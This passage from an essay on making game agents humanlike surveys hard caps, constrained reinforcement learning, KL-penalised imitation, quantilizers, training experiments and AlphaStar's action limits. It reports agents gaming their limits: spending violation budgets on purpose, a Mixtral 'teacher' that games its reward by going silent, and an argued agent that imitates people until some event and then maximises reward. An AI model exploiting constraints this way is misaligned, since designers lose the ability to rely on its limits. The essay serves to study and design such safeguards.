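Duration adds further dimensions, because people can't sustain their top speed. Usain Bolt averaged 10.4 metres per second in his 100-metre world record, but the record speed is 9.3 metres per second over 400 metres and 7.3 over 1,500. If a designer capped a running robot at Bolt's average, it could run 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 23.7 seconds, more than a minute faster than the world record, and cover 37.6 kilometres in an hour.

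The same problem arises when a limit applies to each second separately, because each second is then its own dimension. A person can reach the limit in some seconds but needs the others to recover, while the agent can reach it in all of them. Critics of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, similarly complained that its bursts combined speed with a precision that people do not sustain.

A designer can replace the single cap with a curve that gives the highest average human speed for each duration. This is a big improvement, but three different men hold the records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. An agent that follows the curve would equal or beat all three at their own distances, which none of the men could do.

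### Limits on the combination

The simplest remedy is to copy one real person's whole profile, which means taking all the values from the same performance. In Walker and Caddigan's data, an athlete's best results can come from different seasons. That is fine for studying correlations, but it would give an agent a composite of one man's best days. Mayer's ten results from 2018 do come from a single competition, but an agent that repeated them every weekend would equal the world record each time, so a faithful copy also needs his ordinary and bad days. The copy will also have his weaknesses, which opponents can learn to exploit, and someone has to justify choosing him.

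A joint limit restricts the combination of abilities without tying the agent to one particular person. One version allows a profile only if at least one real person matched or exceeded it on every dimension at once. In the button game, the agent could then play like any of the three people but not combine their strengths, and it would score highest by playing like the balanced player, who gets 6.80 points. As long as the score depends only on the measured abilities, the agent cannot outscore the best person in the sample under this rule. The agent must also keep to one person's profile for the whole match, because if it could be careful in one second and fast in the next, it would again combine different people's strengths.

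Capping the total is easier but much weaker. Suppose an agent may not exceed any specialist's world record or score more than Mayer's 9,126 points overall. It could equal the world records in the discus, pole vault, javelin, shot put, long jump, high jump and 400 metres, score nothing in the other three events, and finish with 9,125 points.

Statistical joint limits use the correlations directly. For two abilities, let z₁ and z₂ be a person's distances from the average in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

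$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For two normally distributed abilities, 99% of people have a squared Mahalanobis distance from the average below 9.2. Someone at the 99th percentile on both has a value of 7.2 if the correlation between them is 0.5, 10.8 if it is zero, and 21.6 if it is −0.5. With a limit of 9.2, the same two scores pass in the first case and fail in the other two, whereas separate limits on each ability would treat all three cases alike. A limit on this distance also excludes unusually bad profiles, so a designer who only wants a ceiling has to apply it only on the upper side.

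A joint limit is hard to set because it requires measurements of the same people on every dimension, whereas records for single dimensions can come from unrelated studies. Daniels noted that the possible combinations of body measurements are practically infinite, so nobody could publish them all in advance. Moroney and Smith recommended tables for pairs of measurements, but thought that larger sets might require mathematical models of the body or fitting every user individually. The ergonomics site Ergoweb describes a later approach to cockpit design, where at least 12 dimensions are important, that models them jointly. Such models are least certain at the extremes, where there are few people, and an optimised agent will exploit any place where the model sets the limit too loosely.

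Linked parameters need less data. The designer measures how errors increase with speed and makes the agent's interface add errors accordingly, instead of limiting speed and accuracy separately. The agent can choose how fast to press but not how often it misses at that speed. If its only choices are the three in the table, it will press 8 times per second. If wrong presses carry no penalty, it will press 12 times per second, as a sensible person with the same choices would. A few well-measured links probably give most designers the most benefit for their effort, although they don't address trade-offs that nobody has measured.

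### When separate records are enough

All this may be unnecessary if the aim is only to rule out impossible single acts. A game server can reject 40 presses per second without checking whether the player is also accurate, or whether anyone could keep up that rate for an hour. For this purpose the box has an advantage over percentile cut-offs because, if its records are correct and up to date, it never rejects anything a human has done. It is also easy to explain and check, one limit at a time.

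The objection is sound for acts that depend on one ability, but many single acts, such as an aimed click, depend on several, and a separate record for each ability cannot rule out a combination no human could achieve. Separate limits also don't restrict how acts add up over time. An agent that presses 12 times per second with 1% errors for an hour would pass the server's test on every press.

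## Hard limits and distribution matching: what the mathematics implies

There are two main ways to build the choice of reference human into an agent's interface or training. A hard limit is a fixed threshold that the agent may not cross, such as 12 presses per second. Distribution matching trains the agent so that the frequencies of its actions resemble those of a human population. The two methods fail in different ways, and a little algebra shows why.

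### Blocking and delaying actions

The simplest hard limit is a filter between the agent and the game that discards any action outside an allowed set. If A(s) is the set of allowed actions in situation s, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A delay restricts the input instead, so that the agent chooses its action at time t from what had happened by time t − d.

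Filters and delays are dependable because they hold however badly training goes. But they don't affect what the agent chooses inside the allowed set. If Q keeps rising with speed, the best allowed action is the fastest one, which is why the agent in the button game always plays at the maximum allowed speed. If Q peaks below the limit because errors outweigh the gain from going faster, the agent stays at that peak and the limit has no effect.

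### Constrained reinforcement learning

Some limits concern a whole match, for example "hardly ever respond in under 148 ms", and a filter on single actions can't express "hardly ever". Constrained reinforcement learning can. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven versions of it. One of the most popular is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi$$

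Here V_r is the expected total reward, V_c is the expected total of a separate cost, and ξ is the upper limit on V_c. The cost might be 1 for each response faster than 148 ms and 0 for any other. Many training methods combine the two into a single objective, V_r − λV_c, where λ is the weight on the cost. They raise λ while V_c is above ξ and lower it while V_c is below ξ.

The best policy normally uses the whole budget. Suppose the agent's present policy has an expected cost below ξ, and a policy that exceeds the budget would bring more reward. The agent could then follow that other policy in a small, randomly chosen fraction of matches. This would raise its expected reward and, if the fraction were small enough, keep its expected cost within budget, so the present policy can't have been the best one. A designer who budgets for one superhuman response per match to allow for accidents should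 expect the agent to use it on purpose, when it would increase reward most.

A bound on an average also permits rare but large violations. With a budget of one violation per match, an agent can play 99 clean matches and make 100 superhuman responses in the next. Wachi and colleagues give a useful inequality: the chance of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that no more than 5% of matches contain a violation, while a budget of 1 allows one in every match.

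*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds δ, the chosen limit on the probability of any violation, into the cost. In a match with 1,000 responses and δ = 0.05, each violation costs 1 − 0.05/1,000 and every other response costs −0.05/1,000. If N is the number of violations, the total cost is N − 0.05. Keeping the average cost at or below zero keeps the average of N at or below 0.05, so the chance of any violation is also at most 0.05. This guarantee is exact only if later steps count as much as earlier ones, though a slightly stricter constant fixes this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that makes ten violations in 1% of its matches and none in the rest averages 0.1 and fails the test, although its 1% chance of any violation is within the 5% limit.

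The strictest versions require the limit to hold with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) does this by letting the agent observe how much of its budget is left and imposing an infinite penalty once the budget has run out. In practice the penalty is large but finite, which usually comes close to the same guarantee. But even a perfect guarantee only keeps the agent within the limit, so an agent that never responds in under 148 ms can still respond in exactly 148 ms every time.

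### Reward minus distance from people

Distribution matching needs a measure of how far the agent's behaviour is from people's. Let h(a) be the probability that a person takes action a in a given situation, and π(a) the probability that the agent does. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, h) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is the average amount of evidence that each of the agent's actions gives someone trying to work out whether the agent or a person is playing, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the agent ever does something that people never do, the divergence is infinite.

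The designer then trains the agent to maximise its reward minus a weight β times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, h)$$

In a game with many steps, r(a) has to include the action's effect on later rewards and penalties. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{h(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a h(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log Z + β log(π\*(a)/h(a)). Substituting this into the objective leaves

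$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π\*. So the best policy's probability for each action is the human probability multiplied by exp(reward/weight), then rescaled. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) treats such a policy as a "pseudo-posterior". Human behaviour serves as the prior in Bayes' rule, and the reward serves as the evidence. The paper also notes that the designer can bound the divergence instead of setting a weight.

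If people choose an action 1% of the time and it earns 5β more than the alternatives, its relative weight rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48. The alternatives' combined weight stays at 0.99, so the agent takes the action 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99) of the time, or about 60%. The table shows other cases.

| Advantage over the alternatives | People do it 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in a million |
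|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 3β | 17% | 2.0% | 0.002% |
| 5β | 60% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 10β | 99.6% | 96% | 2.2% |

When the weight β is large, the agent behaves like the population. As β shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the most rewarding thing that anyone in the population ever does. Lowering β therefore moves the reference human from typical towards extreme, although setting a weight doesn't look like choosing a reference human.

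In the button game, suppose the designer describes the 1,000 people by a normal curve with a mean of 5 presses per second and a standard deviation of 1.46, and the agent chooses a rate each second and earns one point per press. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(rate/β) raises its mean by the variance divided by β and leaves its width unchanged. With β at 1 point, the agent averages 7.1 presses per second, about the 93rd percentile. At 0.5 it averages 9.3, and at 0.3 it averages 12.1, which is above the human record. The fitted curve gives a tiny probability to rates that nobody has reached, and a weak penalty lets the agent choose them regularly.

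### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers replace the weight with a percentile. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of the human distribution, and samples from that fraction in human proportions. Apart from an adjustment at the cut-off, the probability of each action it keeps is

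$$Q(a) = \frac{h(a)}{q}$$

and all other actions get zero. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer for the button game draws from the fastest 10% of recorded rates, which average about 7.6 presses per second if the normal curve fits. It never exceeds the record, because it draws only from rates that people have produced.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

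$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a h(a)\,c(a)$$

This guarantee holds even for harms the designer never thought of. If people do something harmful once in 10,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 1,000. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected reward.

A KL penalty sets no such fixed ratio. In the worked case it made an action 60 times as likely, and a larger reward would have raised the action's probability further, even if that reward was a scoring error. A quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards, so an absurdly high score does no more damage than a lower one that gives the action the same rank.

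The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses separately at each of five steps, a particular sequence can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as it is among people. Ranking whole sequences restores the factor of 10, but there are usually far too many to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for decisions with many steps that assumes the costs are independent.

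Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the direction of the scoring error matters too. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score can overrate an action badly but can't underrate it by much. When only underrating is a danger, either plain imitation or plain optimisation guarantees more. Game scores that ignore human-likeness mostly err by overrating actions, so quantilizing suits this purpose reasonably well.

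*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model of human behaviour it is built on, to the extent that it is more powerful. The objection is fair, and the bound quantifies the added danger. But someone who wants a practice opponent at the 90th percentile doesn't want unlimited power, and a visible percentile probably serves them better than a weight whose effect depends on the size of the rewards.

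### Every step human, the whole match nobody's

So far h has treated a population as if it were one player. Suppose half of the population always presses 6 times a second and the other half always presses 12. An agent with no memory that matches this population will choose between 6 and 12 at random every second, and its KL divergence at each step will be zero. But the chance that it keeps to one rate for ten seconds, as every person does, is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Over a minute it will average close to 9 presses per second, which nobody in the population does.

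The mathematical difference is in the order of two operations. If person i makes up a share wᵢ of the population and has the policy hᵢ, then

$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i \prod_t h_i(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{one person plays the match}} \quad \ne \quad \underbrace{\prod_t \sum_i w_i\, h_i(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{a new person at every step}}$$

Adding a reward makes things worse, because the agent then switches whenever it pays to, and so combines different people's strengths again.

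Memory helps a good deal. If the human model predicts each action from the player's whole history, then after one second with 12 presses it predicts 12 again, and a switch to 6 incurs a large penalty. Real players are less distinct than these two, so the model would need a longer history to distinguish them, and a short memory may never be enough. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* is a partial step in this direction. Its agent chooses from a set of action sequences distilled from human recordings and plays each one to the end. The movements within a sequence are consistent with one another, but the method does not require the next sequence to suit the same person.

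A more direct remedy is to condition the policy on a label z, such as a skill rating or a player's identity. The designer trains h(a | s, z), draws one label before the match, and keeps it until the end. This restores the left-hand side of the formula, provided that people with the same label play alike. Skill ratings only partly meet that condition. In the StarCraft II matches that Peters and colleagues analysed, speed and rating had a correlation of 0.65. If the relationship is linear, the spread in speed among players with equal ratings is still, on average, about 76% of the overall spread (√(1 − 0.65²)). An agent conditioned on a rating could therefore still switch between fast and slow play from one minute to the next in a way that no player with that rating does.

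Conditioning the model on one person avoids mixing different people's behaviour, but few people have left enough recordings to show what they would do in every situation. The model fills the gaps with other people's behaviour, so some of the mixing returns in rare situations. A reward can also still push the agent towards that person's best moments. For most games, I expect the practical compromise to be conditioning on a rating and a few measured habits, such as usual speed.

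### When the human model is itself learned

Nobody has direct access to h, so in practice the designer trains an imitator m on recordings and penalises the agent for departing from m. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that using m in place of h can defeat the purpose of the penalty.

Training an imitator makes the divergence small in one direction, KL(h‖m), which ensures only that m gives a fair probability to whatever people do. The penalty keeps KL(π‖m) small, but neither constraint ensures that KL(π‖h) is small. Suppose people never press 40 times a second, but the imitator gives that rate a probability of 1% for lack of evidence. KL(h‖m) is then only 0.01 nats, which is excellent for an imitator. If 40 presses have an advantage of 5β, the worked case applies and the agent presses at that rate 60% of the time. Its divergence from the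 imitator is about 2 nats, while its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator does not solve the problem. Their imitator considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the recorded behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the demonstrators well, another behaves identically until some event E and then maximises reward. If E has never happened, the recordings fit both programs equally well. If the second program needs Δ extra bits of instructions, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to maximising reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator is roughly Δ bits, however long it continues afterwards.

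More recordings help very little. They rule out the simplest events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In a game, E could be as simple as the first match on a new map.

How much this matters depends on the size of Δ. The extra program needs a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which would probably take hundreds of bits or more, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a total limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. But designers often think in terms of divergence per step, and small amounts add up. At 0.05 nats per response, an agent that makes 1,000 responses per match can diverge by 50 nats in every match. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is undesirable and that the agent is capable enough to find such strategies, and it concerns an ideal imitator that is impossible to compute.

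Cohen and colleagues therefore tried a small version with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The unmodified model served as both the student and the imitator. With a total budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the conversation had gone silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

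For a policy that behaves this way to be within 10 nats of real conversations, roughly one teacher in 22,000 (e¹⁰) would have to do the same. The researchers doubt that even that many do, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silent turns were about as common or more common, although the divergence per token was lower. The experiment shows an agent exploiting simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models.

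As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the recordings and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true human policy is in the set, m(a) cannot exceed h(a), so KL(π‖m) is at least KL(π‖h), and a budget for the first also holds for the second. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this imitator, and pausing for help is awkward in the middle of a match.

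A game designer can remove part of the problem more easily by combining a hard limit with distribution matching. If a filter blocks everything above 12 presses per second, the agent can't make 40, whatever probability the imitator assigns to that rate. This works for inhuman acts that the designer can list in advance. Quantilizers need the same precaution when the imitator supplies their base distribution, because their bound is then relative to the imitator.

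### A number or a dataset

A hard limit needs a number for each channel and time window. The number can come from a published record or a laboratory study, and an opponent can check it with a stopwatch. Constrained reinforcement learning needs the same number and a budget for exceeding it. Neither method requires recordings of the reference human.

Distribution matching requires the designer to decide whose recordings to include and how much each person counts. Suppose the 20 experts in the button game play 50 matches for every one that each of the other 980 people plays. If the model is trained on all matches equally, expert play makes up 1,000 of the 1,980 matches it learns to imitate, although experts are only 2% of the players. Giving each person the same total weight corrects this, but then an ordinary player's single match counts as much as 50 of an expert's, and one odd match can have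 a large effect.

The file must also contain only human actions. If software produced one in 1,000 of the recorded actions, an agent that only imitates will take such actions at about that rate, and few opponents would notice. An agent that also maximises reward will take them 96% of the time if they earn it an extra 10β.

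## Training experiments: penalties, constraints and imitation compared

The mathematics of budgets and penalties assumes that training finds the best policy, but it often doesn't. Several groups have trained agents with hand-written limits or human recordings, and measured how much the agents' behaviour changed and their performance dropped.

### Penalties for shaking and spinning

Fujii and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "biological constraints" for limits on a game agent that come from the human body, and trained a Mario agent under them. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) lists these constraints as sensory error, delays in perceiving and moving, physical fatigue, and a balance between repetition and novelty. Fujii and colleagues suggested adding noise to the game state to imitate sensory error, and delaying the input frames to imitate slow perception. These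 constraints refer to human bodies in general, so someone still has to decide whose sensory error and delay to imitate.

Ho and colleagues focused on two habits of trained agents in 3D games, shaking the camera and spinning. In the test game *Banana Collector*, where the agent earns a point for each yellow banana it touches and loses one for each blue banana, both habits help it search. The researchers assigned each habit a cost. The shaking cost at each step is the number of left-right reversals in the last eight horizontal actions, divided by seven, the maximum possible. The spinning cost is 1 for each complete turn.

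A fixed penalty worked badly. With the penalty weight set at 1, an agent that reverses direction at every step loses as much reward per step as it gains from collecting a banana. The agent trained with this penalty stopped nearly all its shaking, but it had clearly the lowest score of the four agents compared. By the end of training, it was also spinning about as much as the agent with no penalty.

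Ho and colleagues therefore turned the usual constrained problem round. Their method minimises the cost as long as the score stays above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best score of an unrestricted agent. In practice, they adjust the weight Λ on the cost during training:

$$\Lambda = \frac{W}{1 + e^{-(\bar V - V_{\text{th}})/h}}$$

Here V̄ is the average score over the last ten episodes, V_th is the threshold, W is the maximum weight, and h controls how gradually the weight rises. The weight on the shaking penalty is almost zero while the agent is a beginner and close to W once it plays well.

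Agents trained with an adaptive penalty weight scored slightly below the unrestricted agent, shook much less and hardly spun. The researchers also recorded 80 games by eight people, whose skill they don't state. All four agents outscored these people, and one of the two adaptive agents shook about as much as the people did. The agents weren't trained on the human games, which served only as a comparison. The penalty pushes shaking towards zero, and how far it falls depends on the score threshold, so the match with the human rate was partly luck.

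The method did worse in a maze where the agent must look around to find a hidden platform. Whenever the agent did well, the penalty's weight rose and discouraged looking around, so the agent's score fell again. A person in the same maze would presumably look around a lot too, in which case the penalty was suppressing humanlike behaviour.

Lin compared two kinds of penalty on 14 games from DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D environments. One penalised shaking and spinning directly. The other used a program that sorts screen images into a limited number of types, and penalised the agent for returning to a type it had left within the last eight steps. This loop penalty is easier to transfer between games because the designer doesn't need to know which actions turn the camera. The table shows averages over three training runs for five of the games.

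| Game | Cost: no penalty | Cost: movement penalty | Cost: loop penalty | Score: no penalty | Score: movement penalty | Score: loop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting good objects | 105.4 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Hidden platform | 201.3 | 13.4 | 60.5 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Keys and doors | 65.6 | 1.1 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 19.5 | 30.0 |
| Finding goal locations | 170.3 | 1.5 | 71.5 | 93.6 | 39.1 | 60.0 |
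| Sky maze | 109.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Across all 14 games, the movement penalty cut the behaviour cost by 84.5% to 99.9%, and the loop penalty cut it by 7% to 99%. Scores fell in nine games with the movement penalty and in eight with the loop penalty. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, since each average covers only three runs. The behaviour cost also seems to measure the same shaking and spinning that the movement penalty targets, which would give that penalty an advantage.

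In the sky maze, both penalties nearly eliminated the unwanted movement, but the agents also nearly stopped scoring, so a low behaviour cost can mean that an agent is hardly playing. Lin didn't measure human players on these games, so even where the score held up, we can't tell whether a 98% reduction brought the agent to the human level or well past it.

### Limits written as frequencies

A penalty weight is hard to choose because it has no obvious meaning. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) let the designer state how often an event may happen, and the training program sets the weights. In their test arena, an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. It may spend at most 1% of its time in lava and at most 1% with too little energy.

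For comparison, the researchers set the penalty weights by hand, trying seven values for each. With one limit, several of the seven training runs produced an agent that obeyed the limit and did the task well. With two limits, 2 of the 49 combinations did, and with three, none of the 343 did. Basing limits on human reaction delay, speed, accuracy and field of view would mean four limits, so finding good weights by trial and error looks unrealistic.

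Automatic weights had a different problem. When Roy and colleagues added limits on speed and on time off the ground, the agent obeyed all five limits by settling into trivial behaviour, and failed at the task entirely. The researchers solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. It then met every limit and did the task. A similar agent also coped with four limits in a much larger world with buildings and uneven ground, although this took up to 50 million steps of training.

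None of these limits came from measurements of people. A designer could instead count how often typical players jump and use that frequency as the limit, which would make the reference human explicit. An upper limit alone wouldn't reproduce the human rate, because an agent that gains nothing from jumping may never jump. The designer would also need to set a minimum.

### Learning from recordings

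Recordings of people capture both the frequency and the timing of their actions, so nobody has to list them. But an agent that imitates the recordings also picks up the skill level of whoever made them. Lin shows this with racing agents developed with the company Ubitus. Early attempts at imitation failed at hazards such as water pits. The developers then rewarded an agent for reaching situations that appeared in the recordings, and rewarded it more if it also took the recorded action there.

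| Driver | Average lap time |
|---|---|
| All human players | 41.9 s |
| Professional player | 35.4 s |
| Agent rewarded for speed | 37.4 s |
| Agent rewarded for following the best recordings | 35.5 s |
| Agent rewarded for following overly cautious players | 52.0 s |

The agent came within a tenth of a second of the professional after learning from only two expert episodes. When trained by the same method on cautious players, it took 24% longer per lap than the average human. The agent rewarded for speed was already faster than most people need an opponent to be, but it zigzagged along the straights and took the corners wide. Lin shows the imitating agents' smoother driving in pictures but reports numbers only for speed and lap time.

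Macro action quantization (MAQ), the method in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*, restricts the agent to short pieces of recorded behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. A program slides a window along recordings of people and cuts out every run of, say, nine consecutive actions.
2. A neural network learns to compress each run, together with the situation where it began, into one of a small number of codes, such as 16. It also learns to turn a code and a new situation back into nine suitable actions.
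3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses only the code. The agent carries out all nine actions, looks at the result and chooses again.

The researchers tested MAQ on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. For each task, they used 25 recordings of people succeeding, 22 for training and three for testing. The agent therefore had no examples of how people fail.

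The likeness score is based on dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to align them as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance. The result is rescaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the test recordings, compared with one another, score 1. MAQ was added to three existing training algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD. The table gives averages over the four tasks, and its last column shows how often human judges picked the agent when they saw it beside a real person.

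| Agent | Similarity to recordings | Success rate | Taken for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.16 | 11% | 24% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.63 | 39% | 32% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% | 19% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 28% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 68% | 24% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 39% |

MAQ increased similarity for all three algorithms. It also increased success for the two weaker ones, presumably because the recorded movements gave them a head start. The success rate of the strongest algorithm, RLPD, fell by 16 percentage points, largely because of hammering, where it dropped from 100% to 56%.

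The time limit partly explains the hammering result. The test stops after 200 steps, but people took 451 on average to drive in the nail, and the agent had learned to work at a human pace. The average demonstrator would also have run out of time. When the researchers allowed 450 steps, the agent's success rate rose to 72%. They describe its likeness to people as unchanged, although its distance from the recordings grew by about 12%.

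The agent can also learn poor skills from poor recordings, though not consistently. When the researchers trained it on only the lowest-scoring quarter of the door recordings, its success rate dropped from 93% to 3%, while a random quarter gave a success rate of 48%. In hammering, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the lowest-scoring quarter and 23% with the random quarter. With so few recordings, which ones are included may matter as much as how good they are.

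Jacob and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the style of human play without all its weaknesses. Their method, piKL, combines imitation with search, in which a program looks ahead at the consequences of its moves, and uses KL divergence to keep the search close to human play. Ho and colleagues report that in no-press Diplomacy, a version of the strategy board game without negotiation, the policy matched predictions of human play and was strong.

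With a KL penalty, an agent can still prefer the moves that people prefer while making some of their common mistakes less often. Suppose people make a tempting blunder 30% of the time, and the search rates it 3β worse than the alternatives, where β is the weight on the divergence. Under the penalty's formula, the agent will make the blunder about 2% of the time. This suits a designer who wants an expert reference but has mostly ordinary players' games to learn from. It suits a typical reference less well, because typical players do blunder.

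### What the rules and the recordings leave out

The door task shows the weakness of hand-written rules. RLPD without MAQ opened the door 96% of the time, but by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, without gripping it properly. One judge described the hand as "glitching" through the handle. A designer might think to penalise jerky or very fast movements, but would be unlikely to anticipate this. With MAQ, the agent gripped and turned the handle because people had done it that way.

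Ho and colleagues' fixed penalty failed in a related way, even though the designers had listed both habits. The agent cut down on the habit that lost it more reward and kept the other. A longer list would help, but every new item needs a weight or a threshold, and the 343 failed combinations show how quickly setting these by hand becomes unmanageable.

Rules have an advantage over imitation in situations the recordings don't cover. A penalty on shaking still applies in a room that no demonstrator entered, whereas an imitator has to guess there. Rules also leave the agent's skill largely intact. This helps a designer who wants a strong agent without the strange camera movements, but not one who wants a fair opponent, because the restricted banana collectors still beat all eight people's average.

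An MAQ agent that commits to nine actions can't respond to anything that happens during them, so its reactions can be delayed by up to eight steps. The researchers suggest that this delay could replace hand-written ones in strategy games, where agents often act at unnatural rates. It might, but they chose the number of actions by comparing similarity and success rates, not by measuring human reaction times, so a designer who wants a human delay would still have to check it against people.

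### Close to the recordings, or convincing to people

An agent can be close to the human recordings without being human-like in every respect. In three of the four tasks, IQL with MAQ was slightly closer to the test recordings than the other human recordings were. The differences were within the margin of error, but there is a reason to expect such results. On the normal curve for the button game, two random people differ by 1.6 presses per second on average, while an agent that always presses at the mean rate differs from a random person by only 1.2. By this measure, the agent is closer to people than they are to each other, although its perfect regularity would reveal that it isn't human.

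The MAQ researchers asked 19 people to judge videos. In one test, each judge saw a person and an agent side by side and had to pick the person. Judges would pick the agent half the time if the two were indistinguishable. They picked the best agent 39% of the time, so MAQ made the difference harder to see but did not remove it.

RLPD with MAQ looks better in a second test, where judges chose the more human-like of two videos, both of which could show agents. The human recordings won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with MAQ won 71%. But these rates include comparisons with some very unconvincing agents, so the small gap doesn't mean that judges could barely tell RLPD with MAQ from the human recordings.

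IQL with MAQ was closest to the recordings on the distance measure, but judges took RLPD with MAQ for the human more often. One likely reason is that RLPD with MAQ succeeded more often, and viewers notice failure. One judge wrote "Can't even lift the hammer" about an agent without MAQ.

The viewers only watched video of the agent, which is much easier than working with it. A smooth run of nine actions may look natural to a viewer, but a partner holding a nail who moves a hand after the second action would need the agent to stop before the ninth.

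## StarCraft II matches: average-rate caps and burst limits

An opponent learns more about an agent's limits than a viewer does, because the opponent loses to behaviour that the limits allow. In December 2018, two professional StarCraft II players faced an agent whose designers had based its speed limits on human data.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies. They play in real time, so a player who acts faster gets more done. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, in all ten games. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg. Soon after DeepMind released the results in January 2019, players began to argue that AlphaStar had won through speed.

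AlphaStar received a list of units with their positions and health instead of looking at a screen, and it sent commands straight to the game instead of using a mouse, so it could not misclick. It also saw everything within sight of its own units at once, whereas a person sees one screenful and a small overview map. Irpan (2019) finds some of the complaints about speed and camera fair, and describes a game in which MaNa tried to attack with Dark Templars, which are invisible without a detector. AlphaStar began building detectors the instant the Templars came into range.

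### Four caps at once

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, gave the limits shortly after the announcement. They covered four time windows, and the software ignored any action that exceeded a limit.

| Time window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The longest window sets an average-rate cap, and the shortest sets a burst limit. Together they stop an agent from using a minute's allowance of actions in ten seconds, since it can make at most 100 in that time.

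The agent can still save actions for a fight. To have all 50 actions available for a five-second clash, it must have made no more than 50 in the previous 10 seconds, 110 in the previous 25 seconds, and 250 in the previous 55 seconds. Any steady rate up to about 260 APM meets all three conditions, so an agent that plays at 180 APM between fights can more than triple its speed when a fight begins.

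The caps allow the agent to take all 50 actions within one second of the five, a rate of 3,000 APM. The game limits bursts a little more, because it advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds. If the agent acts once per step, 50 actions take 2.25 seconds, which is still 1,333 APM.

Vinyals said the values came from human statistics and that his team had consulted TLO and Blizzard. That leaves open which humans the statistics described and what those people were doing at the time.

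### What the averages hid

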